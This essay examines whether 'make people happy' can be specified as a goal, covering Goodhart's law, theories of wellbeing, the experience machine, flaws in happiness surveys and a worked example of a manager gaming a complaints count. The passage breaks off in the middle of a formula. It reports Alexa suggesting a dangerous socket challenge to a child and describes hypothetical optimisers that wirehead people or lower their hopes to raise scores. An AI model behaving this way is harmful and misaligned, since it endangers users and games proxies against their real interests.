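# Can "make people happy" be specified as a goal? How measures of wellbeing are distorted by those who optimise them

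## What does "make people happy" ask for?

"Make people happy" is an old aim of families, governments, charities and businesses, and some researchers now discuss it as a goal for artificial intelligence (AI). Philosophers have argued since Plato about what would count as achieving it. It is also hard to pursue in practice, because nobody can see happiness directly. Anyone who tries has to work with something visible, which can improve while people's lives stay the same or get worse. A manager whose bonus depends on a low number of complaints can earn it by making complaints harder to file. Syrup containing opium quiets a crying baby, even one who is hungry. A car company promises buyers happiness in its advertisements, but what it counts is how many cars it sells.

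### Goals, proxies and optimisers

A goal is what someone wants to bring about. A proxy is something observable that stands in for the goal, as the number of complaints stands in for customers' contentment. An optimiser is a person, organisation or machine that searches for the actions that score highest on some measure. Optimisation pressure is how hard the optimiser searches and how wide a range of actions it considers. A large company that is free to choose its methods applies more pressure than a tired clerk with a complaints target. An optimiser games the measure when it raises the score in ways that don't advance the goal.

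To specify a goal is to state it precisely enough that anyone who pursues it, by whatever means, brings about what its author intended. Everyday instructions are far less precise, but they usually do no harm because the listener fills in the rest. Someone told to "go and cheer up your grandmother" knows not to drug her. *Happiness*, a chapter of the AI Safety Book, a textbook, describes a case in which the listener filled in nothing. A ten-year-old girl asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge, and Alexa suggested one from the internet, which was to push a charger halfway into a socket and touch a coin to the exposed prongs. The suggestion met her request as worded. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expect more opportunities for such accidents as assistants gain the autonomy to plan and carry out sequences of actions.

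A complete specification would need a rule that gives every available action a number for its effect on people, so that an optimiser can compare the actions. The textbook calls this rule a wellbeing function. Wellbeing here means how well a person's life is going for that person, whatever the right account of that is. Happiness is a narrower term for pleasant feelings or satisfaction with life.

The problem with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who formulated it in the 1970s. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his wording: any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure". A blog essay, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, attributes that version to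 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and objects that it cannot be right as it stands. Goodhart advised on the drafting of New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, the beginning of modern inflation targeting, so he was hardly against targets in general. His own wording is more careful. It describes how a regularity (say, that customers who complain less are more content) tends to weaken once somebody uses it for control. This can happen in several ways, which call for different remedies.

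Goodhart's law takes for granted that there is a goal behind the measure. With happiness, people disagree about the goal as well.

### Four things that "happy" could mean

Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted theories of wellbeing into three families: hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. Social scientists often use a fourth idea, life satisfaction. One way to examine each of the four is to consider what would happen if an optimiser pursued it exactly as stated.

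Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The view is appealing because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who never feels its effects. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, valued a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. An optimiser working from his account would look for the easiest source of long, intense pleasure, whatever that source was. It would choose wireheading, producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain, over a good marriage if wireheading gave the same pleasure with fewer resources.

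Bentham's arithmetic also has the odd consequence that a long enough life of faint pleasures is better than a fulfilling human one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates this with a soul waiting in heaven to be born, which can have either eighty years of a very fulfilling human life or an oyster's life for as long as it likes. If the human life holds 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's holds one, the oyster's total is higher after 80,000 years. Some people accept this, but many say that no length of oyster life would tempt them. John Stuart Mill answered that pleasures also differ in quality, so that reading Shakespeare outranks any amount of animal pleasure, as people who know both will confirm. Critics have long replied that if the extra value does not come from duration or intensity, it must come from something other than pleasantness. With Mill's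 amendment, an optimiser would still need to know which pleasures are higher, by how much, and whether enough of a lower one can ever make up the difference.

**Life satisfaction** is a person's own overall rating of their life, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Much of its appeal is that each person applies their own standard, but this lets an optimiser raise the rating by either improving the life or lowering the standard. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2020) summarises Michael Plant's argument about the second method, which he calls automaximisation. If only a person's own aims for their life count, people can make their lives go as well as possible by choosing aims that are trivially easy to meet, such as having hair. A literal optimiser would persuade them to do this. The account also gives no score to creatures that have no view of their lives as a whole, such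 as dogs and babies, so an optimiser of life satisfaction could neglect them without lowering its score.

**Getting what one wants.** According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are actually fulfilled, not merely believed to be. Economists adopted this approach largely because pleasure is hard to measure and compare between people, whereas choices can reveal what people prefer.

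Taken literally, the view that more satisfied desires make a better life implies that an optimiser should hand out a drug Parfit imagined. The drug gives no pleasure but creates a very strong desire for another dose every morning, and anyone who goes without suffers severely. It is free and never runs out, so an addict satisfies one more powerful desire every day than other people do. The natural repair is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. But suppose an orphan has trained for the monastery from his earliest years. He could become a cook or a gardener outside, but he has no idea what such a life would be like, and he chooses to stay. It seems possible that he would have been better off leaving. Philosophers therefore turn to the desires a person would have if fully informed. But John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician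 who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some people are willing to say that this is the best life for her, while others find that absurd.

Each repair makes the theory more believable but harder to use. Economists were drawn to desires because they could observe what people buy. An optimiser loses that advantage when it has to guess what people would want if they knew everything relevant.

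Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and health, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. An optimiser that took the list literally would impose these goods on everyone, with compulsory lessons and assigned friends. Critics commonly call such theories élitist for this reason. Defenders can answer by adding autonomy, or living one's own life by one's own informed choices, to the list, so that imposing a good on somebody destroys another good. The AI Safety Book questions whether the list still contains several independent goods if nothing counts unless the person freely chooses it and is happy with it.

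Lists also have to be complete. If a philosopher leaves a good off the list, a colleague can correct the mistake, but an optimiser given that list will give up any amount of the missing good for a tiny gain in a listed one. The optimiser also needs to know how much of one good is worth giving up for another. T. M. Scanlon, whose own view of a good life includes personal relations and success in one's rational aims, thought it unlikely that any theory would explain how to compare such things, because so much depends on context.

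### The experience machine

The choice of theory may matter less for ordinary lives than this suggests. As the Happier Lives Institute observes, a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on every plausible account. But an optimiser could produce lives that are far from ordinary, and the most famous test of hedonism involves such a life.

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that stimulates the brain so that its users feel they are writing a great novel or making a friend while they float in a tank. They choose their experiences in advance, two years' worth at a time, and once inside they believe everything is real. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after them. Nozick thought that we would not use such a machine, for three reasons. People want to do things, as well as feel that they are doing them.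 They also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone in the tank is neither brave nor kind nor anything else. Finally, the machine would confine them to a world no deeper than what human beings can construct.

Better machines do not remove the discomfort. Nozick imagined a transformation machine, which turns its users into whatever sort of people they wish to be, and a result machine, which produces in the world any result they would have produced. He was bothered most that all these machines live people's lives for them. In 1989 he added a case with no technology in it. A man takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children, but the critics only pretend to admire his work, his wife has secret affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out. Few parents would want that life for a child, however pleasant it feels.

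If only pleasure mattered, choosing to plug into Nozick's experience machine should be easy, and for decades most philosophers thought the common refusal to do so disproved hedonism. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, presented the scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 preferred reality, though often not for Nozick's reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused had rejected part of the scenario, for instance because they worried that the machine might break down. Some participants mentioned their responsibilities to other people, although the question concerned only what would be good for themselves.

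Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, reversed the story. In his version, a man comes to the door, explains that your life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the answers of his undergraduates, who had never studied philosophy. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to return to reality. Of those told that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, 13% did. A third group, told that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, split evenly. De Brigard concluded that people hold on to the life they know, virtual or not, a tendency that psychologists call status quo bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) makes the same argument and adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

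The Monaco group is De Brigard's best evidence, since half of them turned down a life that was both real and wealthy. But each group had only 24 students, and reversing the scenario doesn't remove the bias, which now favours the machine. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that life in the machine was the familiar one for De Brigard's students. So the 54% who would leave everything they knew for a reality they had heard nothing about do seem to care about reality.

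Weijers tried to make the machine and reality equally familiar. His students read about a stranger named Boris who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and had enjoyed himself mostly in the machine. About 55% said Boris should now choose the machine for his own sake, compared with 16% who would plug in themselves after reading Nozick's version. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) breaks this gap of about 40 percentage points into three steps. Tidying up the story accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and dividing Boris's past evenly for 12. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to the familiar, so a preference for the status quo would explain between 12 and 24 of the 40 points.

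Attachment to other people may explain some of the rest. In 2018 Weijers described a machine to 140 American adults, and 42% thought accepting a permanent place in it would be best for them. A second group of 101 read that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own. The machine offered only simulated versions of these people, but 68% of this group would still accept.

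Rowland returned to the case of Boris and made the two lives equally pleasant. A strict hedonist should call this a tie, yet 73 of 81 participants chose the real life for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the form didn't offer a tie as an option. But Rowland had asked participants to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A second objection is harder to answer. If choosing reality means giving up no pleasure, anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it, so the result shows that people give reality some weight but not how much. De Brigard's figures help to show how much. Far more of his students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. Rowland takes this to mean that many people value both pleasure and reality and will give up reality for enough pleasure.

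Kelly Inglis's 2021 study comes closest to what a literal optimiser might build. In it, every sentient being is plugged into a machine that supplies constant, heroin-like bliss without a simulated world. Only 5.3% of her participants, at a Chinese university, thought this a good future to aim for. Disgust, or moral feelings about doing something to everyone at once, may have lowered that number, but even if we allow generously for both, it is far below the share who would choose a machine for Boris or for themselves.

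### Whose happiness, when, and how to add it up

Even if we settled on a theory of wellbeing, we would still need to specify whose happiness counts. "People" might mean one company's customers, everyone now alive, or also those not yet born, and the reasons for caring about people's pain seem to extend to animals. The AI Safety Book also considers digital minds, artificial beings that might one day feel pleasure more intensely than humans and need fewer resources. If such minds existed, an optimiser that allocated resources to produce the most happiness might give very little to humans.

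The period over which happiness is counted also matters. Studying and exercise are often unpleasant now and worthwhile later, so an optimiser that counted only the next week's happiness would cancel both. One that added up happiness over a whole life would still ignore the order in which it came. Nozick asked his readers to compare two lives with the same total happiness, one in which it steadily rises and one in which it steadily falls. He thought most people would prefer the first and would even give up some happiness to have it.

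"Make people happy" also doesn't specify how to combine happiness across people. Suppose two people have happiness levels of 8 and 4, for a total of 12 and an average of 6. Adding a third person at 3 raises the total to 15 but lowers the average to 5, so an optimiser of the total should add that person and an optimiser of the average should not. Removing the person at 4 from the original pair would raise the average to 8. Neither rule accounts for how evenly happiness is spread. Somebody who says "make people happy" has probably never thought about which rule they mean, and in ordinary life they don't need to.

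### Does changing the person count?

If a measure depends on people's feelings or wishes, an optimiser can raise it by changing their circumstances to suit them or by changing what they feel or want. Parfit's drug and Plant's easy aims both work in the second way. Hardship also changes what people want, without anyone planning it, because people with poor prospects learn to want little. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences.

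The economist Amartya Sen made this a central objection to judging lives by pleasure or satisfied desire. He argued in the 1980s that people who live for years in poverty or subjection often stop wishing for what they will never get and learn to take pleasure in small things. Their contentment then hides how badly off they are. One of his examples was a health survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after the great famine. Widowers complained of poor health far more often than widows did, although Sen saw little reason to think the widows were healthier. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described talking with severely malnourished women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme reached them, they had apparently felt no anger about their situation because they knew no other. Sen and Nussbaum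 both proposed to look instead at what people are actually able to do and be, which Sen called their capabilities. Their approach is close to the objective list and open to the same charge of telling contented people that they are mistaken.

The charge has some force, because adaptation is not always a loss. Someone who comes to love chess after an injury stops them running has also fitted their wishes to their circumstances, and it would be presumptuous to call their happiness false. The cases that trouble people most tend to involve ignorance or pressure. The orphan monk had no idea of life as a gardener, and the women in Andhra Pradesh had never had clean water. But a test based on information and freedom would have to specify how much of each is enough. Without such a test, an optimiser can count every change in what people want as a success, and lowering their hopes is often the easiest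 change to make. If the optimiser may not change people at all, it has to rule out therapy, consolation and most of education.

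## How well can happiness be measured when nobody has a reason to distort it?

O'Connor (2022) notes in *Measuring Progress* that most members of the OECD, a group of mainly wealthy countries, now collect data on how people rate their own lives. Respondents have little to gain from giving a high or low rating, and O'Connor knows of no evidence that they distort their answers to influence politicians. Their answers therefore give a fair idea of how much error a measure of happiness contains before anyone tries to raise the score.

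### Questions, diaries and smiles

The most common instrument is the life-satisfaction question, such as "how satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days?" In a variant, the Cantril ladder, people place themselves on a ladder with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom. Both measure how people judge their lives, and someone can judge their life a success while feeling miserable at the time.

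Researchers measure momentary feelings through experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people at random times to record how they feel. This is a nuisance for participants, so in 2004 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues introduced a less burdensome substitute, the day reconstruction method. Participants divide the previous day into episodes, such as the drive to work or dinner with a friend, and rate their feelings during each one. Weighting the ratings by the length of the episodes gives an estimate of how pleasant the day was. Kahneman at first preferred such measures to life satisfaction. By 2018, according to O'Connor, he had concluded that people care more about being satisfied with their lives than about being happy in the sense he had been measuring.

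Researchers can also look at brain activity or faces. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, cite evidence that people who smile more intensely also report higher wellbeing about two years later. But they explain that bodily signals cannot replace questions. To learn which brain patterns go with happiness, researchers must compare scans with what people say about how happy they are, so the scans are useful only if those answers mean something.

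### Do the answers track anything real?

Kaiser and Oswald tested people's reports of their satisfaction against what they did next. They used surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for between 20 and 34 years, with about 700,000 observations. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health, and Kaiser and Oswald checked whether they had moved house, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital by the following year.

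People who gave lower satisfaction ratings were more likely to leave, for example by moving house or changing jobs. In nine of twelve comparisons, a model with a single satisfaction score predicted these exits better than a model with a set of facts about the person, including income, employment, education and marital status. The margins were often small, as with house moves in Germany, where the two models explained 9.1% and 8.9% of the variation. For job changes in Britain the gap was wider, at 4.4% against 2.0%. The pattern also held in comparisons of the same people across different years, so it doesn't come merely from gloomy people being restless.

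Some people may have rated their job badly because they had already decided to leave it. Satisfaction with a job or a flat is also narrower than satisfaction with a life. The evidence on whole lives is more scattered, but it also suggests that ratings predict what happens later. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* mentions a 2001 study in which people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of suicide over the next 20 years, and another in which more satisfied adolescents went on to report higher incomes as adults. The ratings clearly contain information, but a series of experiments on pain shows that it is harder to say what that information is about.

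### Pain as people feel it and as they remember it

In *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) followed 154 people having a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube) and 133 having shock-wave treatment for stones. Patients reported their pain throughout the procedure and afterwards judged its total amount. Their judgements correlated with the pain at the worst moment and in the last three minutes. They hardly depended on how long the procedure took, even though the colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993, *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*).

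If endings weigh so heavily, adding some milder pain to the end of a painful experience should improve the memory of it. Kahneman and his colleagues tested this with cold water. In one trial, volunteers held one hand in water at 14°C for a minute. In another, they held the other hand in equally cold water for a minute, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree, which still hurt. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, nearly 70% chose the longer one, according to Mind Hacks' *Why you might prefer more pain* (2013).

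Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the idea on 682 outpatients at a Canadian hospital. Once the tube was fully inserted, staff opened a sealed envelope. For a random half of the patients, it contained instructions to let the tip rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients did not know which group they were in. Those who had the extended procedure reported less pain in the final three minutes (1.7 out of 10, against 2.5) and afterwards rated their total discomfort lower (4.4 out of 10, against 4.9). Only 8.3% of them ranked the colonoscopy as the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences, compared with 14.0% of the ordinary group.

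The extra minutes must have added to the pain, since these patients went through the usual examination and then had some more discomfort. The recordings are too noisy to confirm this, because examinations varied so much in length that the two groups did not differ significantly in average duration (28 and 27 minutes) or average pain. Patients' memories were partly accurate. Remembered discomfort correlated quite well with average pain during the procedure (0.56), and less well with pain at the worst moment (0.44) or at the end (0.33). But it barely correlated with duration (0.10). Sedation doesn't explain this, because the correlation with duration was 0.01 among patients who had received no anaesthetic.

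Suppose an examination causes pain at level 4 for eight minutes and level 8 for the last two, which adds up to 48. Leaving the tube in for three more minutes at level 2 would raise the total to 54. But if patients remember something like the average of the worst moment and the last one, the remembered pain would fall from 8 to 5. An optimiser that minimised total pain would therefore take the tube out after ten minutes, while one that minimised remembered pain would leave it in. The second might also choose a drug that erased the memory over one that stopped the pain.

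If the first optimiser averaged the momentary pain instead of adding it up, it would make the opposite decision, because the three mild minutes lower the average for the examination from 4.8 to about 4.2. To avoid this, it would have to average over the whole day, including the hours after the patient has gone home.

In *More pain or less?* (1996), the philosopher John Broome asked whether doctors should prolong a patient's pain so that the patient will think the episode less bad. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, replied that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma. A practical argument for the longer procedure is that people who remember a colonoscopy as less bad may come back for the next one, which could catch a cancer early. In the trial, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the others returned, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among patients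 who were otherwise unlikely to return, the figures were 43% and 32%. That is a reason to care about memories, but it depends on the patient's future health, which neither optimiser was counting.

### Which of two groups is happier?

Comparing groups is also difficult because each person has to turn a feeling into a number. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* calls each person's rule for doing this a reporting function. Researchers who average the answers assume that every step on the scale represents the same change in feeling, and that a given number means the same thing to different people and at different times.

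Averaging survey answers assumes that the steps between them are equal, and this assumption can determine which group appears happier. Many surveys offer three answers: "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". In a hypothetical village of ten people, everyone answers "pretty happy". In a second village of ten, six people answer "very happy" and four answer "not too happy". If a researcher scores the answers 3, 2 and 1, the second village comes out ahead, with an average of 2.2 against 2. But if the true happiness levels behind the three answers are 10, 8 and 0, the same answers give the first village an average of 8 and the second an average of 6.

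Bond and Lang (2019) point out in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that each answer covers a range, so a village can give happier answers and still be less happy on average. Suppose the second village had six very happy people and four pretty happy ones, while everyone in the first was pretty happy. The second would score higher however the three answers were spaced. But if "pretty happy" runs from 4 to 7, everyone in the first village might be at 6.9, while the second has six people at 7.1 and four at 4.1. The first village then averages 6.9 and the second 5.9.

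Statisticians usually deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve within each group. Bond and Lang show that the ranking of two groups' averages then holds under every rescaling only if the two curves have the same spread. Suppose group A averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and group B averages 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Replace every person's happiness x with eˣ, which keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the upper end of the scale. For a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the new average is e to the power m + s²/2. Group A now averages about 4.5 and group B about 7.4, so B ranks above A. Survey answers that record only an order give no reason to prefer x to eˣ.

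In the empirical companion to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings, including that happiness dips in middle age and that American women have become less happy. None held without some assumption about how happiness is distributed. Lang told Medical Xpress (2019) that governments should look instead at indicators such as suicide, longevity, illness and environmental damage.

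Someone would then have to decide how much each indicator counts, and happiness surveys are one of the few ways to find out. O'Connor gives the example of the misery index, which adds the unemployment rate to the inflation rate as if people minded them equally, but survey evidence suggests they mind unemployment nearly twice as much. Bond and Lang include that trade-off among the nine findings they say the surveys cannot establish.

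### How uneven are the steps?

Few of their critics dispute the mathematics, but they question whether people use scales in the ways that a reversal requires. *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) shows that changing the spacing can reverse a result only if the groups differ in opposite directions at different points on the scale. The first pair of villages met this condition, because the second village had more people at both the top and the bottom. The spacing must also be strongly uneven. In German survey data, Kaiser and Vendrik found reversals impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic characteristics.

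Kaiser and Oswald's evidence on exits also suggests that the steps on the satisfaction scale are roughly even. The chance of leaving a job or a home falls in a nearly straight line as satisfaction rises. If the steps were very uneven, the line would be straight only if an opposite unevenness in how feelings lead to action happened to cancel them out. That coincidence is possible, however, and the lines do curve a little.

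In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025, revised June 2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to move sliders along a line to show how far apart the numbers had been in their minds. They scored the unevenness of the gaps from 0, when all the gaps are equal, to 1, when a single gap takes up the whole scale. Their preferred estimate of the average was 0.17, and very few respondents scored above 0.5. About 36% of respondents who passed the checks said they had meant the gaps to be equal.

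Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mildly uneven. Sliders left in random positions would score about 0.3 on average, so 0.17 is some way from perfectly even, but most of their other methods gave lower figures. In the first example of the two villages, the ranking reverses when "pretty happy" lies more than 60% of the way up the scale, a score just above 0.2. Reversing the ranking in this example, which was built to be fragile, therefore takes slightly more unevenness than the average person shows, although a three-answer scale and an eleven-point one are only roughly comparable.

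The researchers then reran the analyses behind more than 28,000 estimates in 73 economics papers. If any spacing is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign, so that something that seemed to raise wellbeing seems to lower it. If the spacings are only about as uneven as people's own, 25% can. Most of these estimates were already weak. Almost none of the papers' main results that were statistically significant at the usual 5% level could change sign under a plausible spacing.

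The direction of an effect depends much less than its size on how far apart the points on the answer scale are assumed to be. Unemployment lowers life satisfaction and income raises it under most plausible spacings, but the amount of income that would make up for losing a job can vary substantially.

### One person's seven and another's

Even if the steps on a happiness scale were equal, people's scores would not be comparable if some people grade more generously than others. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) measured this generosity with questions that should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. About 3,350 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered 18 such questions and also rated their lives.

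People differed mainly in how high their numbers were overall and how much of the scale they used. Those who gave high numbers to circles and other test items also tended to give high numbers to their own lives. A circle's darkness has nothing to do with how good someone's life is, so part of the apparent difference in wellbeing between people must be a difference in grading. Removing grading differences and random error cut the variance in wellbeing across the sample by more than half. Measuring inequality in happiness from the raw answers would therefore have greatly exaggerated it.

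The correction barely changed the links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age or income, but it changed several of the links with anxiety. The authors attribute this to where answers typically fall on the scale. People agreed more about how to use the region around 70, where life satisfaction answers tend to fall, than the region where anxiety answers cluster. Caspar Kaiser, who evaluated the paper for The Unjournal, a service that publishes reviews of research, called it a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples.

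Some respondents round their answers to a few numbers on the scale, such as 0, 5 and 10, and Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that less educated people do so more often. When researchers control for income, education often appears to do little for life satisfaction, or even to reduce it. Barrington-Leigh attributes much of this result to rounding, which has also led researchers to underestimate the benefit of income.

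### A scale that moves

A person's own grading can change too. In the United States and many other rich countries, average life satisfaction has barely risen over decades of economic growth, even though richer people are more satisfied than poorer ones at any given time. This is called the Easterlin paradox, after the economist Richard Easterlin, who thought that people's expectations rise with their incomes and leave them no happier. Alternatively, people may have become happier but also begun to grade their lives more strictly. The "best possible life" at the top of the ladder is better than it was in 1959, so a life has to be better to reach the seventh rung.

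Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, work out what the second explanation would imply. People tend to rate their past lives lower than they rated them at the time. For example, a woman might answer 7 today, as she did five years ago, but now say that she was at 6 back then. If her memory is right, her old 7 is equivalent to a 6 on her present scale, and her satisfaction has risen by a point. When Prati and Senik apply this idea to American surveys from 1959 to 2008, allowing for errors of memory, the flat trend becomes a substantial rise, roughly in step with national income.

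Average reported life satisfaction in Ukraine was no lower in 2023, after the Russian invasion, than in 2018. Correcting for changes in how people use the scale, by the same method, turns this into a considerable fall. But Ukrainians may remember peace as better than it felt, which would produce the same result. Prati and Senik accept that no study has yet separated a change in how people feel from a change in how they rate it, and they suspect that both happen. As evidence that the scale shifts, they report that most people they asked thought the meaning of 0 and 10 had changed for them over time.

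An earlier study by the same two authors seems to count against large shifts. Germans in a long-running survey looked at nine drawings of how satisfaction might change over the years and chose the one most like their own life. A contributor to *Shifts in subjective well being scales*, an online discussion, was impressed by how well the drawings they chose matched the answers they had given at the time. But with only nine drawings to choose from, a slow drift might not change which one somebody picks.

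If expectations have cancelled the benefits of economic growth, a government that wants happier citizens should look elsewhere, but if people have only become stricter in rating their happiness, growth has been working all along. Amartya Sen's example of widows in Bengal poses a similar problem, since their answers alone could not show whether they felt well or had learned to call poor health good.

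### Which comparisons the answers can bear

Differences in grading do the least harm when comparing large groups at the same time. As O'Connor argues, individual quirks tend to cancel out in an average. But this works only if generous graders are equally common in both groups, and Benjamin and colleagues found that this is not always true of demographic groups. A randomised experiment solves most of this problem because chance puts similar numbers of strict and generous graders in each group. If people randomly assigned to a job-training programme report clearly higher life satisfaction than the control group, the programme probably made them more satisfied, unless it also changed how they use the scale.

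Comparisons of reported happiness over a year or two are more reliable than comparisons over half a century, but a war or a pandemic can apparently change how people use the scale quickly. Answers can also show who is struggling, though a one-point difference between two people is weak evidence that one is happier than the other.

The most ambitious use of survey answers is to weigh one benefit against another. British government guidance encourages officials to assess the costs and benefits of policies by their effects on life satisfaction. To choose between a jobs scheme and a tax cut, officials need to know how much more one helps than the other. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that these ratios between effects were the least reliable results. An optimiser would face the same problem with every decision.

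Even exact ratios might leave something out. *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, a post by Benjamin's co-author Miles Kimball on his blog Supply-Side Liberal, describes an experiment with hypothetical choices. People were more likely to choose an option with a higher income than to predict that it would make them happier or more satisfied. Some may have been choosing badly, but others may have wanted the money for something that a question about their own satisfaction does not cover, such as their children's future.

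## Why does a measure go wrong when someone is rewarded for it?

Survey answers contain errors even when nobody gains from them. Someone who is paid for a better score has a reason to look for places where the score differs most from the truth. Whether they find any depends on what they can do, as the example of a complaints office shows.

### An office that counts complaints

The customers of an office have 100 grievances a month, and each grievance has a 0.5 chance of becoming a complaint. The owner wants fewer grievances but sees only complaints, so she pays the manager more when there are fewer complaints. The manager has 10 units of effort. A unit of repair, such as fixing the billing system, removes 6 grievances. A unit of suppression, such as lengthening the complaint form, lowers the chance that a grievance becomes a complaint by 0.04, but adds 1 grievance because people dislike long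 forms.

If the manager puts *s* units into suppression and the rest into repair, customers have 40 + 7*s* grievances, and each becomes a complaint with probability 0.5 − 0.04*s*. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of complaints.

| Suppression | Repair | Grievances | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 7 | 61 | 23.2 |
| 6 | 4 | 82 | 21.3 |
| 7 | 3 | 89 | 19.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 110 | 11 |

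A manager who is free to choose will put everything into suppressing complaints. The owner then sees 11 complaints, the best figure in the table, but her customers have more grievances than if the manager had done nothing.

If the manager can put at most 6 units into suppression, perhaps because the form is the only thing she controls, repairing with all 10 units still produces the fewest complaints, so the bonus works as the owner hoped. If the limit is 7 units, she gets the fewest complaints by putting 7 into suppression and 3 into repair. Complaints fall only from 20 to 19.6, but grievances more than double. So a pay scheme that works for a manager with few ways to suppress complaints fails for a more capable one.

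This happens with little warning. The first unit of suppression raises complaints from 20 to 21.6, because it takes effort away from repair. A manager who experimented cautiously would conclude that suppression doesn't work and go back to fixing the billing system. Only someone who can plan a large change, or stumbles on one, discovers that enough suppression lowers complaints.

### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

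*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 management article, collects real cases like this. In one, an American insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who received too little wrote angry letters, but those who received too much usually kept quiet, so new employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

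Kerr suggests four causes. Managers are drawn to simple numerical standards, and they overvalue the parts of a job that are easy to see. Some are hypocrites who are getting the behaviour they claim not to want. Others put fairness or morality ahead of efficiency. A better measure would help with the first two causes but not with hypocrisy, because an owner who is privately satisfied with fewer complaints has no use for a count of grievances.

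Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that the folly is sometimes deliberate and sensible. Organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and rewarding one while hoping for the other can help them pursue both. This may explain some of Kerr's cases, but hardly the insurer's, since overpaying claims served none of the company's goals.

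Kerr's examples don't show what a clear-sighted employer should do, so Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built a model to answer that question in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. An employee divides her attention among several tasks. The employer can measure only some of them, perhaps with error, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the measured result. Unlike in most earlier models, the employee does not dislike all work, so she will do a certain amount without a bonus and divide it among the tasks as the employer asks.

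Imagine a carer in an old people's home who willingly works eight hours for a fixed wage. Her job is to clean the rooms and keep the residents company, but only cleanliness can be measured. Suppose the value of her day is the hours of company multiplied by the hours of cleaning, so four hours of each gives a value of 16. Once the home pays any bonus for cleanliness, an hour of cleaning earns her more than an hour of company, so she moves all her time to cleaning. With no hours of company, the value of her day is zero, even if the bonus leads her to work a ninth hour.

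Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this. If employees who give more attention to one task give less to another, and their work is worthless without a task that nobody can measure, the best pay scheme of this kind is a fixed wage with no bonus. The result holds even for employees who don't mind risky pay, although economists had usually explained weak bonuses by employees' dislike of it.

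When the unmeasured task is useful but not vital, a smaller bonus may be best. If the employer can measure the first task perfectly, the right bonus for an hour of it is

B₁ − B₂ × d,

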